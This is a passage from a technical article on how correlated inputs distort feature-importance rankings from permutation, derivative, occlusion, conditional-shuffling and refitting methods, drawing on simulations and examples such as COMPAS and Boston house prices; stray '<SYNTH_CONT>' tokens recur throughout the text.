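| ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ | 8 and 2 | 2 and −1 |

The permutation scores use the linear-model formula, 2 × *b*² × variance. Within each model, shuffling, fixed steps and the sizes of the derivatives all give the same order. The order differs only between models. For example, swapping the coefficients in 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ would put *x*₂ first. The models all fit the data equally well, so the ranking depends on which one the training procedure produces.

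Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes each coefficient in small steps proportional to the prediction error times the input's value. The coefficients of two identical inputs get identical steps, so the difference between them never changes. They end at ½ and ½ if they start at 0 and 0, but at 2 and −1 if they start at 1.5 and −1.5. A small penalty on the squared coefficients would pull both towards ½ from any starting point. The lasso, which penalises their absolute sizes instead, tends to keep one input from a correlated group at random and discard most of the others, according to *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*.

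The scores in the table describe their functions correctly. The arbitrary choice came earlier, when training settled on one function. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) instead treats this as a fault of the scoring methods. It argues that recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit shouldn't change which factor counts as important, a reasonable requirement for a scientist, and that many methods fail it by redistributing the importance arbitrarily.

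Nearly identical inputs cause almost the same problem. If the correlation is 0.99 and the outcome equals *x*₁, the model 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ has a mean squared error of 0.02, so it still explains 98% of the variance. Its permutation scores are still about 8 and 2.

### Directions in which the data never vary

In all three models, raising both inputs by 1 raises the output by 1, so the two derivatives add up to 1. The data determine this sum but provide no evidence about what happens when *x*₁ rises and *x*₂ falls. Raising *x*₁ by 1 and lowering *x*₂ by 1 changes the output by 1 in the first model, 0 in the second and 3 in the third.

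Neural networks with many inputs can have hundreds of such directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Its training data lie on a flat surface with fewer dimensions than there are inputs, just as the cases with *x*₁ = *x*₂ lie on a line in a plane. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to a hidden unit's weights. The part of the weights that points away from the surface therefore keeps its random starting value. With high probability, the part of the derivatives that points away from the surface has a length of at least

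√(½ × share of hidden units that are active × share of directions that lie off the surface)

If half the units are active and 80% of the directions lie off the surface, this is about 0.45. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small step off the surface can change the predicted class when there are enough unused directions compared with hidden units. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing squared weights reduces the problem.

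The proofs assume that the data lie exactly on a flat surface and that only the hidden layer's weights change during training. Real data fit the first assumption only roughly. In a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, 153 directions account for 95% of the variance. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) adds that nobody can count the unused directions of a real dataset exactly. Still, the proofs give reason to think that a ranking of pixels by derivative partly reflects the weights' random starting values.

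Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a trained network's derivatives lies in directions in which the data can vary. They generated images of handwritten digits that have 1,024 pixels but can vary in only 10 directions around any given image. They then trained an ordinary classifier on these images and divided the length of its derivatives along those 10 directions by their full length. For random derivatives, this ratio would be about 0.1. The classifier averaged 0.31, so roughly nine tenths of the squared length lay outside those 10 directions.

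Multiplying the derivatives by the inputs raised the score to 0.40. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from deliberately altered images, raised the score of the plain derivatives to 0.68. In the ordinary network, the score rose quickly early in training but declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues prove that even a classifier that makes no test errors can have derivatives that point entirely away from the data in almost half of all cases.

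Some researchers argue that the part of the gradient pointing away from the data explains nothing, even if the model is highly sensitive to changes in that direction. That seems right for someone who wants to know which pixels distinguish real digits. But an auditor worried about tampering needs that part too, because an attacker could use it to change a prediction.

### How random forests share credit

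Forests tend to divide credit among correlated inputs because different trees use different ones. Altmann, in *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, gives the example of a forest that predicts heart attacks from a person's weight yesterday. If an analyst adds today's weight, the trees use each about equally often, so each gets about half of weight's importance. Another input might then rank first, even though weight matters as much as before.

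*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* derives a formula for this division under the ideal predictor. Suppose all variables follow bell curves with a variance of 1, and *p* inputs each have a correlation of *τ* with the outcome and *c* with one another. Each of them then scores

2 × (*τ* / (1 − *c* + *pc*))²

With *τ* = 0.6, two uncorrelated inputs score 0.72 each. If their correlation is 0.9, they score 0.20 each, and five inputs with the same pairwise correlation score 0.03 each. An independent input whose correlation with the outcome is 0.5 scores 0.50 throughout, so it ranks below the pair when they are uncorrelated but above them once their correlation exceeds 0.2. Toloşi and Lengauer had observed in experiments in 2011 that a less informative input can rank first and that scores depend on the size of the correlated group.

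Negative correlation has the opposite effect. With *τ* = 0.4, two uncorrelated inputs score 0.32 each, but with a correlation of −0.5, each score rises to 1.28. Both inputs rise with the outcome although they tend to move in opposite directions, so an accurate prediction needs both.

One response is to remove the lowest-ranked input, train a new forest, recalculate the scores and repeat. In an example with two inputs correlated at 0.9 and four weaker independent ones, the correlated pair initially ranked below the other four. After the procedure removed one of the pair, the other rose to first place.

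### When a forest inflates the scores

Correlation can also make forests score inputs too highly. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated a linear outcome with 12 inputs. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another, and the rest were independent:

| | Correlated inputs | Independent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Large coefficient | *x*₁ and *x*₂: 5 | *x*₅ and *x*₆: −5 |
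| Small coefficient | *x*₃: 2 | *x*₇: −2 |
| No effect | *x*₄: 0 | *x*₈ to *x*₁₂: 0 |

For the true function, the formula 2*b*² gives *x*₁ and *x*₅ the same score and *x*₄ a score of zero. In the forests, the correlated inputs scored well above independent inputs with coefficients of the same size, and *x*₄ scored clearly above zero.

Strobl and colleagues identify two causes of the inflation. One is that a tree picks its first split by looking at each input alone. Because *x*₄ moves with the three inputs that do have an effect, the outcome rises by 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8 for each unit of *x*₄, more than twice the size of the slope for *x*₅. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) repeated the simulation in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* and found that *x*₄ had a correlation of 0.79 with the outcome, compared with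 −0.36 for *x*₅. The inflation was strongest in forests whose trees were offered only a few randomly chosen inputs at each split. These trees use *x*₄ more because *x*₁ and *x*₂ are often unavailable.

The other cause is that shuffling an input also breaks its link with the other inputs. Once some trees rely on *x*₄ as a substitute for *x*₁, shuffling *x*₄ makes their predictions worse.

Nicodemus and colleagues found that the forest scores lay between those from regressions on one input at a time and those from a regression on all 12. The scores moved closer to the 12-input regression when each split had more inputs to choose from. When no input affected the outcome, correlation inflated the scores by only about 0.014. An input with no effect therefore gets a substantial score only if it is correlated with one that does affect the outcome.

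Whether this is an error depends on the purpose. Nicodemus and colleagues point out that genetic markers close together on a chromosome are correlated, so high scores for a whole cluster can help locate the variant that matters. In a smaller study meant to find the truly influential inputs, the same scores would mislead. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* likewise calls such scores "not outright wrong", though they may surprise people who are used to regression coefficients.

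The results on sharing and inflation seem to conflict because they hold different things fixed. The formula for sharing fixes each input's correlation with the outcome, so the coefficients shrink as the inputs become more correlated with each other. Strobl and colleagues fix the coefficients, so each input's correlation with the outcome grows. In that case, a linear model's scores should stay the same.

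Altmann's simulation supports this. The outcome was the sum of four inputs plus a little noise, and the correlation between two of the inputs ranged from 0 to 0.99. The linear models gave all four inputs nearly equal scores at every correlation level. When the correlation exceeded 0.5, the forests ranked the correlated pair in the top two places, with an average rank of about 1.5 compared with 3.5 for the other two inputs. Support vector machines, another type of flexible model, showed the same effect, but more weakly. Altmann attributes the forests' inflated scores mainly to poor predictions for the unrealistic cases that shuffling creates.

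### An accurate forest with no important inputs

The breast cancer model in the scikit-learn documentation, which has about 97% test accuracy but no apparently important inputs, is a forest of 100 trees. Shuffling any single measurement reduces its accuracy by at most 0.012, even on the training data. On the test data, the changes look like chance. Trees that don't use the shuffled measurement can outvote those that do. The documentation warns that other types of model may be less robust. In the table of identical inputs, for example, shuffling *x*₁ raises the error four times as much in the model 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ as in the model *x*₁.

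The documentation's remedy is to cluster the inputs:

1. Calculate the rank correlation between each pair of inputs.
2. Treat 1 minus the size of that correlation as the distance between them, and group inputs that are close together.
3. Choose by eye how close the members of a cluster must be.
4. Keep one input from each cluster and train a new forest on those inputs.

The new forest is also about 97% accurate, so the discarded measurements added almost nothing. When a measurement is shuffled, the forest has fewer substitutes for it, so the permutation scores are more informative.

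However, these scores come from a different model, so an auditor can't use them to determine which measurements the original forest used. They also depend on two arbitrary choices: the distance threshold that defines the clusters, and the rule that keeps whichever member of each cluster comes first in the table. A high score is best read as evidence about the whole cluster, because a discarded measurement may be just as informative as the one kept.

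### The range of importance over all good models

Another approach is to report the range of an input's permutation importance across near-optimal models, which Fisher and colleagues call model class reliance. The analyst chooses a class of models, such as all linear models, and a tolerance. A model in the class is near-optimal if its loss exceeds that of a reference model by no more than the tolerance.

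An analyst can drop the input with little loss of predictive performance if the highest value is low, because no good model in the class relies much on it. If the lowest value is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on it.

Correlation widens the range. Suppose two inputs have a variance of 1 and the outcome is their average plus noise. Take as the class all weighted sums whose weights add up to one, and allow a squared error up to 0.02 above the best possible. Each input then has this range:

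| Correlation between inputs | Lowest importance | Highest importance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 4.5 |

These scores use the full formula for linear models, including the covariance with the residual, because the residuals of every model except the best one correlate with the inputs. For example, when the inputs are uncorrelated, the weights can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. An input with weight 0.6 has a covariance of −0.1 with the residual, so it scores 2 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.60.

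When two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, a good model can ignore either one or depend on it heavily. The lowest importance each input can have in a good model is therefore zero, so an analyst can drop either one, but not both.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and whose formula is secret. They fitted a flexible class of models to the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They shuffled race and sex together, and separately shuffled age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony as a group. Among models within about 10% of the reference model's error, shuffling race and sex multiplied the loss by 1.00 to 1.56, while shuffling the other group multiplied it by 1.77 to 3.61.

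The ranges don't overlap, so every near-optimal model in the class relied more on age, prior offences and the charge than on race and sex. This is much stronger evidence than a single model's ranking. But once Fisher and colleagues allowed for sampling error, the ranges widened to 1.00–1.73 for race and sex and 1.62–3.96 for the other inputs, which overlap slightly. Any conclusion about COMPAS itself also assumes that some good model in the class relies on these inputs as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check.

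The main practical obstacle is computation, since finding the extremes means searching the whole class. In 2019, Fisher and colleagues gave workable procedures for linear models and for the flexible models they used on COMPAS, but described the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

### Scoring correlated inputs as a group

Shuffling correlated inputs together removes much of the ambiguity. When the two identical inputs are shuffled as a group, the group's score is 2 in all three models, although the individual scores add up to 2, 1 and 10. Each case receives a matching pair of values, so the models are never tested on cases where the two inputs differ. Adding up the derivatives of the identical inputs also removes the ambiguity, since the total is 1 in every model.

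A group score doesn't show which inputs in the group matter. Maasland, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm*, tried to turn group scores back into individual ones. They shuffled inputs in pairs and retrained the model each time. An input's final score is a weighted average of its own score and those of its pairs, with more weight on more strongly correlated pairs. In simulated data, shuffling one input at a time misranked two equally important inputs with a correlation of 0.9, while the pairwise method ranked them correctly.

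When Maasland and colleagues instead correlated an important input with an irrelevant one, the important input's score fell and the irrelevant one's rose. A simple case shows why. Suppose the outcome equals *x*₁, which has a variance of 1, and *x*₂ is an irrelevant input whose correlation with *x*₁ is 0.9. Retraining a linear model with *x*₁ shuffled raises the squared error by 0.19, because *x*₂ can largely replace *x*₁. Shuffling *x*₂ costs nothing, and shuffling both costs 1. The final scores are

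- *x*₁: (0.19 + 0.9 × 1) / 1.9 = 0.57
- *x*₂: (0 + 0.9 × 1) / 1.9 = 0.47

The irrelevant input ends up with more than 80% of the important one's score.

Group scores can also hide terms that cancel. In the linear model containing 0.36*x*₁ − 0.36*x*₂, shuffling the two near-copies together preserves the cancellation, so the group scores almost zero. That score is accurate for data in which the two inputs always agree. But if they were readings from two sensors and one failed, the predictions could change sharply, and an auditor could not have foreseen this from the group score.

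## How far do shuffled samples fall outside the data, and how much does that distort rankings?

When two inputs are correlated, shuffling one of them creates pairs of values that rarely or never occur in the data. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. In real cases, the gap *x*₁ − *x*₂ has a standard deviation of 0.45, and about one case in 370 has a gap larger than 1.34 in either direction. After a shuffle, the gap's standard deviation is 1.41, and about a third of cases exceed 1.34. Zhu and Apley plot 100 such cases before and after shuffling. The real cases form a narrow diagonal band, but many of the shuffled ones lie far outside it, towards the two empty corners.

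Shuffling one feature can create impossible combinations of values. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (Pagliaro and La Barbera, 2026) describes models that identify gamma rays from the faint flashes they cause in the atmosphere. The inputs include the total brightness, width and length of each flash's image, and its density, the logarithm of brightness divided by width times length. Shuffling the width alone produces records that no image could, because the density contradicts the other three values.

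An auditor may still want to know how the model responds to impossible combinations of inputs. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that changing inputs independently forces a model to extrapolate, but also gives insight into the model's mechanism. A trained model's scores can mislead when someone uses them to estimate importance scores for the true function, because the model may match that function closely on real cases and poorly everywhere else.

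Hooker and colleagues are concerned with this second use. In the first version of their paper, *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) called shuffling methods flawed. In the later, more careful version, Hooker and colleagues accept that whether to treat correlated inputs as separately changeable depends on the application, and they focus on the errors that extrapolation adds.

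### Ten inputs with known coefficients

Hooker and colleagues measured those errors with the same ten-input simulation that they used to test the linear-model formula. The outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise, and all the inputs were independent except *x*₁ and *x*₂, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. By the formula, the correct scores are the same in both cases:

| Inputs | Coefficient | Correct score | Correct rank (10 = most important) |
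|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 10 |
| *x*₉ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 9 |
| *x*₁ to *x*₅ | 1 | 0.167 | tied for 4 to 8 |
| *x*₈ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 3 |
| *x*₇ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 2 |
| *x*₆ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

They generated 50 datasets of 2,000 cases for each correlation. On each dataset they trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, then shuffled each input in the training data and averaged the resulting ranks.

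With independent inputs, the linear models, forests and networks all ranked the inputs correctly. When *x*₁ and *x*₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and networks ranked those two above *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅, although all five have the same coefficient. They also often ranked them above *x*₉, which has a larger coefficient. An analyst who repeatedly discards the lowest-ranked input could therefore keep both correlated inputs and lose a more influential one.

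In a second experiment, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of *x*₁ and *x*₂ to 0.8, so both inputs should tie with *x*₈ at an average rank of 4. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the number of cases from 100 to 5,000. In small datasets, even a modest correlation made *x*₁ and *x*₂ look more important than *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅, especially in the forests' out-of-bag scores. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, more data only reduced the error, and the average rank stayed at 5 or above. This is probably because a larger sample fills in the corners when the correlation is weak but leaves them almost empty when it is strong.

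The result for neural networks may depend on the training procedure. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the first experiment with different software. At a correlation of 0.9, the scores for *x*₁ and *x*₂ were again inflated in their forests, but in their networks the scores stayed close to those for independent inputs. The networks also predicted new data more accurately than the forests.

High accuracy on real cases doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, however. Zhu and Apley trained three models on 10,000 cases with four inputs, two of which, *x*₂ and *x*₃, had a correlation of 0.9. They chose the true function so that *x*₁ and *x*₂ should score about the same, *x*₃ should score less and *x*₄ should score zero. All three models explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation, which is close to the best possible. The square roots of their permutation scores were:

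| Model | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *x*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.03 |
| Boosted trees | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 0.15 |

The network's scores follow the expected pattern. The scores for *x*₂ and *x*₃ are closer together in boosted trees, which add up many small trees, and their order is reversed in the random forest. Zhu and Apley also tested the models on new cases with independent inputs, which fill the corners. The boosted trees, and especially the forest, were much less accurate there than the network.

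### How a forest fills the empty corners

A simpler example from Hooker and colleagues shows where the forests' errors come from. The outcome is *x*₁ plus a little noise, and *x*₂ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with *x*₁. They trained forests on 200 cases at a time, repeated this 100 times, and mapped the average predictions with *x*₁ on the horizontal axis. Because only *x*₁ affects the outcome, the lines of equal prediction should be vertical. They were roughly vertical where there were data but turned diagonal in the corners, where the predictions also depended on *x*₂.

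Each tree divides the square of possible inputs into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each leaf. Every corner belongs to some leaf, even if the nearest training case is far away. In the corner with a high *x*₁ and a low *x*₂, the tree predicts a low outcome if the leaf extends from cases where both inputs are low, and a high outcome if it extends from cases where both are high.

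Suppose half the cases are at (0.1, 0.1) and half at (0.9, 0.9), and the outcome equals *x*₁. A split at either *x*₁ = 0.5 or *x*₂ = 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly. Suppose half the trees in a forest split on *x*₁ and half on *x*₂. At (0.9, 0.1), the first half predict 0.9 and the second half predict 0.1, so the forest predicts 0.5, although the true value is 0.9.

Shuffling *x*₂ gives half the cases the other group's value, and the forest's prediction for each of them is then wrong by 0.4, so the score is ½ × 0.16 = 0.08. Shuffling *x*₁ also gives 0.08, so the useless input scores as high as the only useful one. With the true function, *x*₁ would score 0.32 and *x*₂ would score zero. A real forest would split on *x*₁ more often, because *x*₁ is still the better predictor at a correlation of 0.9, but some trees would use *x*₂.

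This explains why an irrelevant input gets a score. To explain why two relevant inputs can both score too highly, Hooker and colleagues add that when *x*₁ and *x*₂ rise together, their combined effect on the outcome is stronger, so the trees split more often on at least one of them.

Scoring each tree separately, as the out-of-bag method does, can add to the inflation. Suppose the outcome in the two-group example is *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is 0.2 in one group and 1.8 in the other. A tree that splits only on *x*₁ attributes the whole difference of 1.6 to that input, although *x*₁ causes only half of it. Averaged over the individual trees, each input's score is 0.64, twice the correct 0.32. Scoring the forest as a whole gives 0.32 for each input, because averaging the predictions first cancels the trees' opposite errors.

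### Neural networks away from their training data

A neural network's predictions in the corners depend on details of training that the data barely constrain. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same kind of data, with *x*₂ again irrelevant. The networks' predictions agreed closely where there were data but diverged sharply farther away. Hooker and colleagues suspect this is related to the wild swings that high-degree polynomials make beyond the range of their data.

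This instability raises importance scores even if the networks' predictions are right on average, because errors in either direction increase squared error. Suppose a network's predictions for the shuffled cases have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its errors on real cases are negligible. Shuffling *x*₂ then raises the squared error by 0.04, about a quarter of the correct score for *x*₁ (0.167).

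A ranking from a single network can therefore depend on chance. Zhu and Apley trained networks on 100 separate samples of 200 cases in which two nearly identical inputs had about equal effects. The average scores were close to the correct ones, but individual networks often ranked one input well above the other. In the most extreme case, the square roots of the two permutation scores were 0.20 and 0.93. All the networks predicted real cases about as well as the noise allowed.

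Averaging several networks' predictions before shuffling should help, since errors that differ between networks partly cancel. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, recommend scoring the combined model instead of averaging the separate models' scores. They show that when the loss is convex, as squared error is, the combined model's excess error is no larger than the average excess error of its members. But averaging can't remove an error that most members share. A random forest, for example, averages many trees and still gives the irrelevant input a score.

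### House prices in Boston

The distortion can be much larger when a model's predictions have no natural limit. Borgonovo and colleagues predicted the typical value of owner-occupied homes in 506 areas around Boston from 13 inputs. These values, in thousands of dollars, average 22.5 with a variance of 84.3. Their most accurate model, a linear regression with interactions between pairs of inputs, explained about 92% of the variance in the test data.

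Plain shuffling ranked ZN, which measures how much residential land is zoned for large plots, first with a score of about 220. That is suspiciously high, because with independent inputs and a perfect predictor, no input can score more than twice the outcome's variance, or about 169 here. Guessing the average value for every area would give a squared error of 84.3, so the model with ZN shuffled did far worse than a model with no inputs.

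Borgonovo and colleagues then restricted the shuffle to values that were plausible given the other inputs. ZN's score fell to about 0.72, and the crime rate's score fell from about 95 to 0.65. The property-tax rate and highway access became the two most important inputs.

Restricting the shuffle can lower a correlated input's score even in a perfect model, because it also changes what the score measures. That is unlikely to explain most of this drop. For this effect alone to cause a 300-fold drop in a purely linear model, the other inputs would have to explain about 99.7% of ZN's variance. Shuffling ZN freely also produced a long tail of extreme predictions, and the restricted shuffle removed most of it, which suggests extrapolation. The size of the correction depends on the method, though. Knockoffs, another way of generating plausible values, left ZN with a score of 54.

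This regression is probably less stable than a plain linear model because it includes interactions. If *x*₂ and *x*₃ nearly always agree, the terms 10*x*₁*x*₂ − 10*x*₁*x*₃ almost cancel in real data, so their large, opposite coefficients add little to the squared error that least squares minimizes. Shuffling *x*₂ breaks the cancellation, and the resulting error grows with *x*₁.

Shapley values have the same weakness when the software fills in unknown inputs without regard to the known ones. For one house worth $8,800, the model predicted $6,000, but the tax rate received a Shapley value of $448,000. The calculation had used predictions as low as minus $1 million. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, widely used software for tree-based models, fill in values this way by default.

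The other two models were more robust. In the neural network, highway access scored about four times as high under plain shuffling as under restricted shuffling, but both methods put the same two inputs first. The random forest's scores changed much less than those of the other models. Its highest-ranked inputs were the share of lower-status residents and the number of rooms.

Forests were the most distorted models in the ten-input simulation but the least distorted here. A forest's predictions are averages of outcomes in the training data, so they stay within the range of those outcomes. This limits the error that any shuffle can cause, whereas the products in the regression have no such limit. But in the simulation, the inputs' correct scores were equal or close together, so a modest error was enough to reorder them.

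### A test for extrapolation in forests

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, designed a test that warns when shuffling an input forces a random forest to extrapolate. It measures how far each shuffled case lies from the training cases that determine its prediction, which are the ones in the same leaves. Some distance is normal even for an independent input, so the test also needs a standard of comparison:

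1. Add a column of random numbers between 0 and 1 to the data and train the forest. This baseline input is independent of all the others by design.
2. Shuffle one real input. For each case, calculate the average distance to the training cases that share its leaves, over all the trees.
3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline input.
4. Average the difference between the two distances over all the cases.
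5. Swap the two distances at random within each case, many times over, and count how often the average difference is more extreme than the one observed. This proportion is the *p*-value.

A small *p*-value means that shuffling the real input moved cases further from the relevant training data than chance would explain. The analyst doesn't have to retrain the forest for each input or model how the inputs depend on one another.

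Foote and Krizanc tested the method on simulated datasets of 500 cases with eight inputs. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.75, the *p*-values for that pair were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median *p*-value for each independent input was well above 0.5. The method also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of a random angle, which have zero correlation even though each nearly determines the other. A table of correlations would not have shown this dependence.

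Weaker dependence was harder to detect. In another simulation, three inputs had correlations of 0.75 with one another and three more had correlations of 0.25. The test clearly flagged the first group, but for the second, the middle half of the *p*-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.75. The second group's permutation scores were only slightly inflated. Foote and Krizanc still warn against treating 0.05 as a strict threshold, because a small distortion can matter when several inputs have similar scores.

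They also applied the test to data on 178 Italian wines, where the task was to identify which of three grape varieties each wine came from, using 13 chemical and physical measurements. The four measurements with the most inflated scores, including alcohol and colour intensity, had much lower *p*-values than those with little inflation.

Foote and Krizanc judged the scores against conditional permutation, which keeps each shuffled value plausible given the other inputs. This standard is questionable. In one simulation, six of the eight inputs belonged to correlated groups, and plain shuffling ranked the two independent inputs last, while conditional permutation ranked them first. If the outcome is the unweighted sum of eight inputs with equal variances, plain shuffling of the true function scores all eight equally, so part of the difference between the two rankings would remain even with a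 perfect model.

The test measures how far shuffled samples fall from the data, which doesn't always lead to error. A model that happens to predict correctly far from the data would still fail the test, and a low *p*-value doesn't show how wrong an importance score is. The distances also depend on the inputs' units, so an input with large values can dominate them unless the analyst rescales the data.

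A more serious limit is that with many inputs, all cases are roughly equally far apart, and changing one input hardly affects the distance. Foote and Krizanc simulated datasets of 50 to 150 cases with 10 to 250 inputs. As the number of inputs grew, the *p*-values for dependent inputs rose until the test no longer detected them, with every distance measure they used.

To solve this, they combine the inputs into a few components before training. They reduced 630 genes from a prostate cancer study to seven components. Three of these had the lowest *p*-values and the largest differences between plain and conditional scores. The evidence was weak because there were only 34 test cases. The scores also describe components instead of genes, and a component that mixes many genes may be hard to interpret.

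### Steps, slopes and baselines

The other families also change one input while holding the rest fixed, so they can leave the data too. How far they go depends on the size of the change. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1, the share of cases with a gap larger than 1.34 is:

| Change to *x*₁ | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Step of 0.1 | 0.3% |
| Step of 1 | 22% |
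| Occlusion with the average value | 18% |
| Shuffling | 34% |

A small step barely changes the share of samples that fall outside the data, and a derivative doesn't move the sample at all. Hooker and colleagues therefore expect derivatives to avoid extrapolation. A derivative can still reflect the model's behaviour in directions in which the data never vary, but it doesn't depend on predictions far from the data.

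Staying close to the data has a cost, because a model may change abruptly in a gap between real cases. Suppose half the values of *x*₁ lie between 0 and 0.3 and half between 0.7 and 1, *x*₂ is independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is

*f* = [*x*₁ above 0.5] + 0.1*x*₂

where the bracket equals 1 when *x*₁ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. At every real case, the derivative is 0 for *x*₁ and 0.1 for *x*₂. A step of 0.1 in *x*₁ never reaches the threshold either, so both methods rank *x*₂ first. Shuffling *x*₁ carries half the cases across. If the model predicts perfectly, *x*₁ scores 0.5 and *x*₂ scores 0.0017. Shuffling gives the better account of what drives the predictions here, and it creates no unrealistic cases because the inputs are independent.

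Larger perturbations make extrapolation a problem again. Slack and colleagues, cited by Hooker and colleagues, distorted the explanations from the popular methods SHAP and LIME by changing how a model behaved outside the data. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model to predictions at altered copies of a case.

Occlusion moves some cases much further from the data than others. In the correlated example, a case near the average hardly moves when the average replaces *x*₁. But if both inputs equal 2, the replacement produces the pair (0, 2). Among real cases with *x*₂ = 2, *x*₁ averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so a value of 0 is about four standard deviations below average for such cases. Occlusion scores for extreme cases therefore depend most on extrapolation. A baseline outside the input's range, such as a body weight of 0 kg, moves every case outside the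 data.

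## Do conditional shuffling, refitting and local effects repair the ranking?

Conditional shuffling and refitting avoid most of the extrapolation that plain shuffling causes. Conditional shuffling substitutes only plausible values, such as weights realistic for a person's height. Refitting trains a new model without the input and compares the two models' losses on real cases. Both methods also lower the score of any input that has a close substitute. The local effects method moves the input in small steps near real cases and adds up the changes in output, which leaves those scores high.

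### Shuffling among similar cases

Strobl and colleagues introduced conditional permutation for random forests in 2008. As Zhu and Apley describe it, the procedure is:

1. List the other inputs that are strongly correlated with the input of interest.
2. In each tree, collect the values at which the tree splits on those other inputs, and use them as boundaries to divide the cases into groups.
3. Shuffle the input of interest among the tree's out-of-bag cases, but only within each group.
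4. Measure the rise in the tree's error, and average over the trees.

People then exchange weights only with others of similar height.

*Conditional permutation importance revisited* acknowledges that the groups are difficult to choose. Cutting ten correlated inputs at one point each creates 1,024 groups, which leaves about two cases per group in a dataset of 2,000. Broad groups can leave inputs strongly correlated. If two inputs follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, dividing the cases at the median of one input leaves a correlation of 0.78 within each half, so shuffling within the halves still produces many unrealistic pairs.

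### Shuffling residuals and generating knockoffs

Fisher and colleagues proposed a version without groups. It trains a second model to predict the input from the other inputs, shuffles that model's residuals, and adds each shuffled residual to the prediction for its new case. Suppose a person 190 cm tall weighs 105 kg, 15 kg more than predicted for that height. If that residual goes to a person 150 cm tall whose predicted weight is 60 kg, the method adds only the extra 15 kg, giving 75 kg.

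The sum can still be impossible. Borgonovo and colleagues give an example with two inputs that lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. Some of the new values fell outside that range, as happens when a prediction of 0.97 receives a residual of 0.08. Their remedy is to shuffle on a different scale:

1. Replace each value with the value at the same percentile of a standard bell curve, so that the 95th percentile becomes 1.64.
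2. Predict the input from the others on this scale, and shuffle the residuals.
3. Convert the results back to the original scale by percentile.

The new values can't leave the observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the altered cases have the same distribution as the real ones if the rescaled inputs are jointly normal.

That condition can fail badly, as it does for the sine and cosine of a random angle. Knowing the sine leaves two possible cosines, equal in size and opposite in sign, so the best prediction of the cosine is always zero. The residual therefore equals the cosine itself, and shuffling the residuals is the same as plain shuffling.

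Knockoffs are artificial copies of the inputs, generated without looking at the outcome. Swapping any input with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the inputs and knockoffs unchanged. An input's score is the rise in the model's loss when its knockoff replaces it. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes a test by Watson and Wright that uses knockoffs to judge whether inputs improve a model's predictions beyond what other chosen inputs provide.

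Generating good knockoffs also requires a model of how the inputs depend on one another. Borgonovo and colleagues apply the percentile conversion and then generate knockoffs on the new scale. In the ten-input simulation with a correlation of 0.9, this method and their residual method both gave nearly the correct conditional scores for linear models and neural networks, with more variation for random forests. On the Boston house price data, however, the two methods gave very different scores for the same input.

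### Refitting

Refitting removes an input and trains a second model on the rest with the same learning algorithm, so neither model has to predict for an altered case. This requires one extra training run per input, and differences between runs add noise to the scores.

Hooker and colleagues also consider shuffling the input before refitting. A good learning algorithm should learn to ignore the shuffled column because it is useless, but keeping it gives both models the same number of inputs, which makes their predictions easier to compare statistically. A fourth option is to replace the input with conditional draws and then refit, which they regard as essentially the gold standard.

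One test of shuffling before refitting used a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Most inputs ranked about the same as under the forest's ordinary out-of-bag scores, but temperature fell from important to unimportant, probably because the dataset also records how warm the air feels. An analyst who selected inputs by the ordinary scores might have kept temperature instead of the year.

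### A shared target

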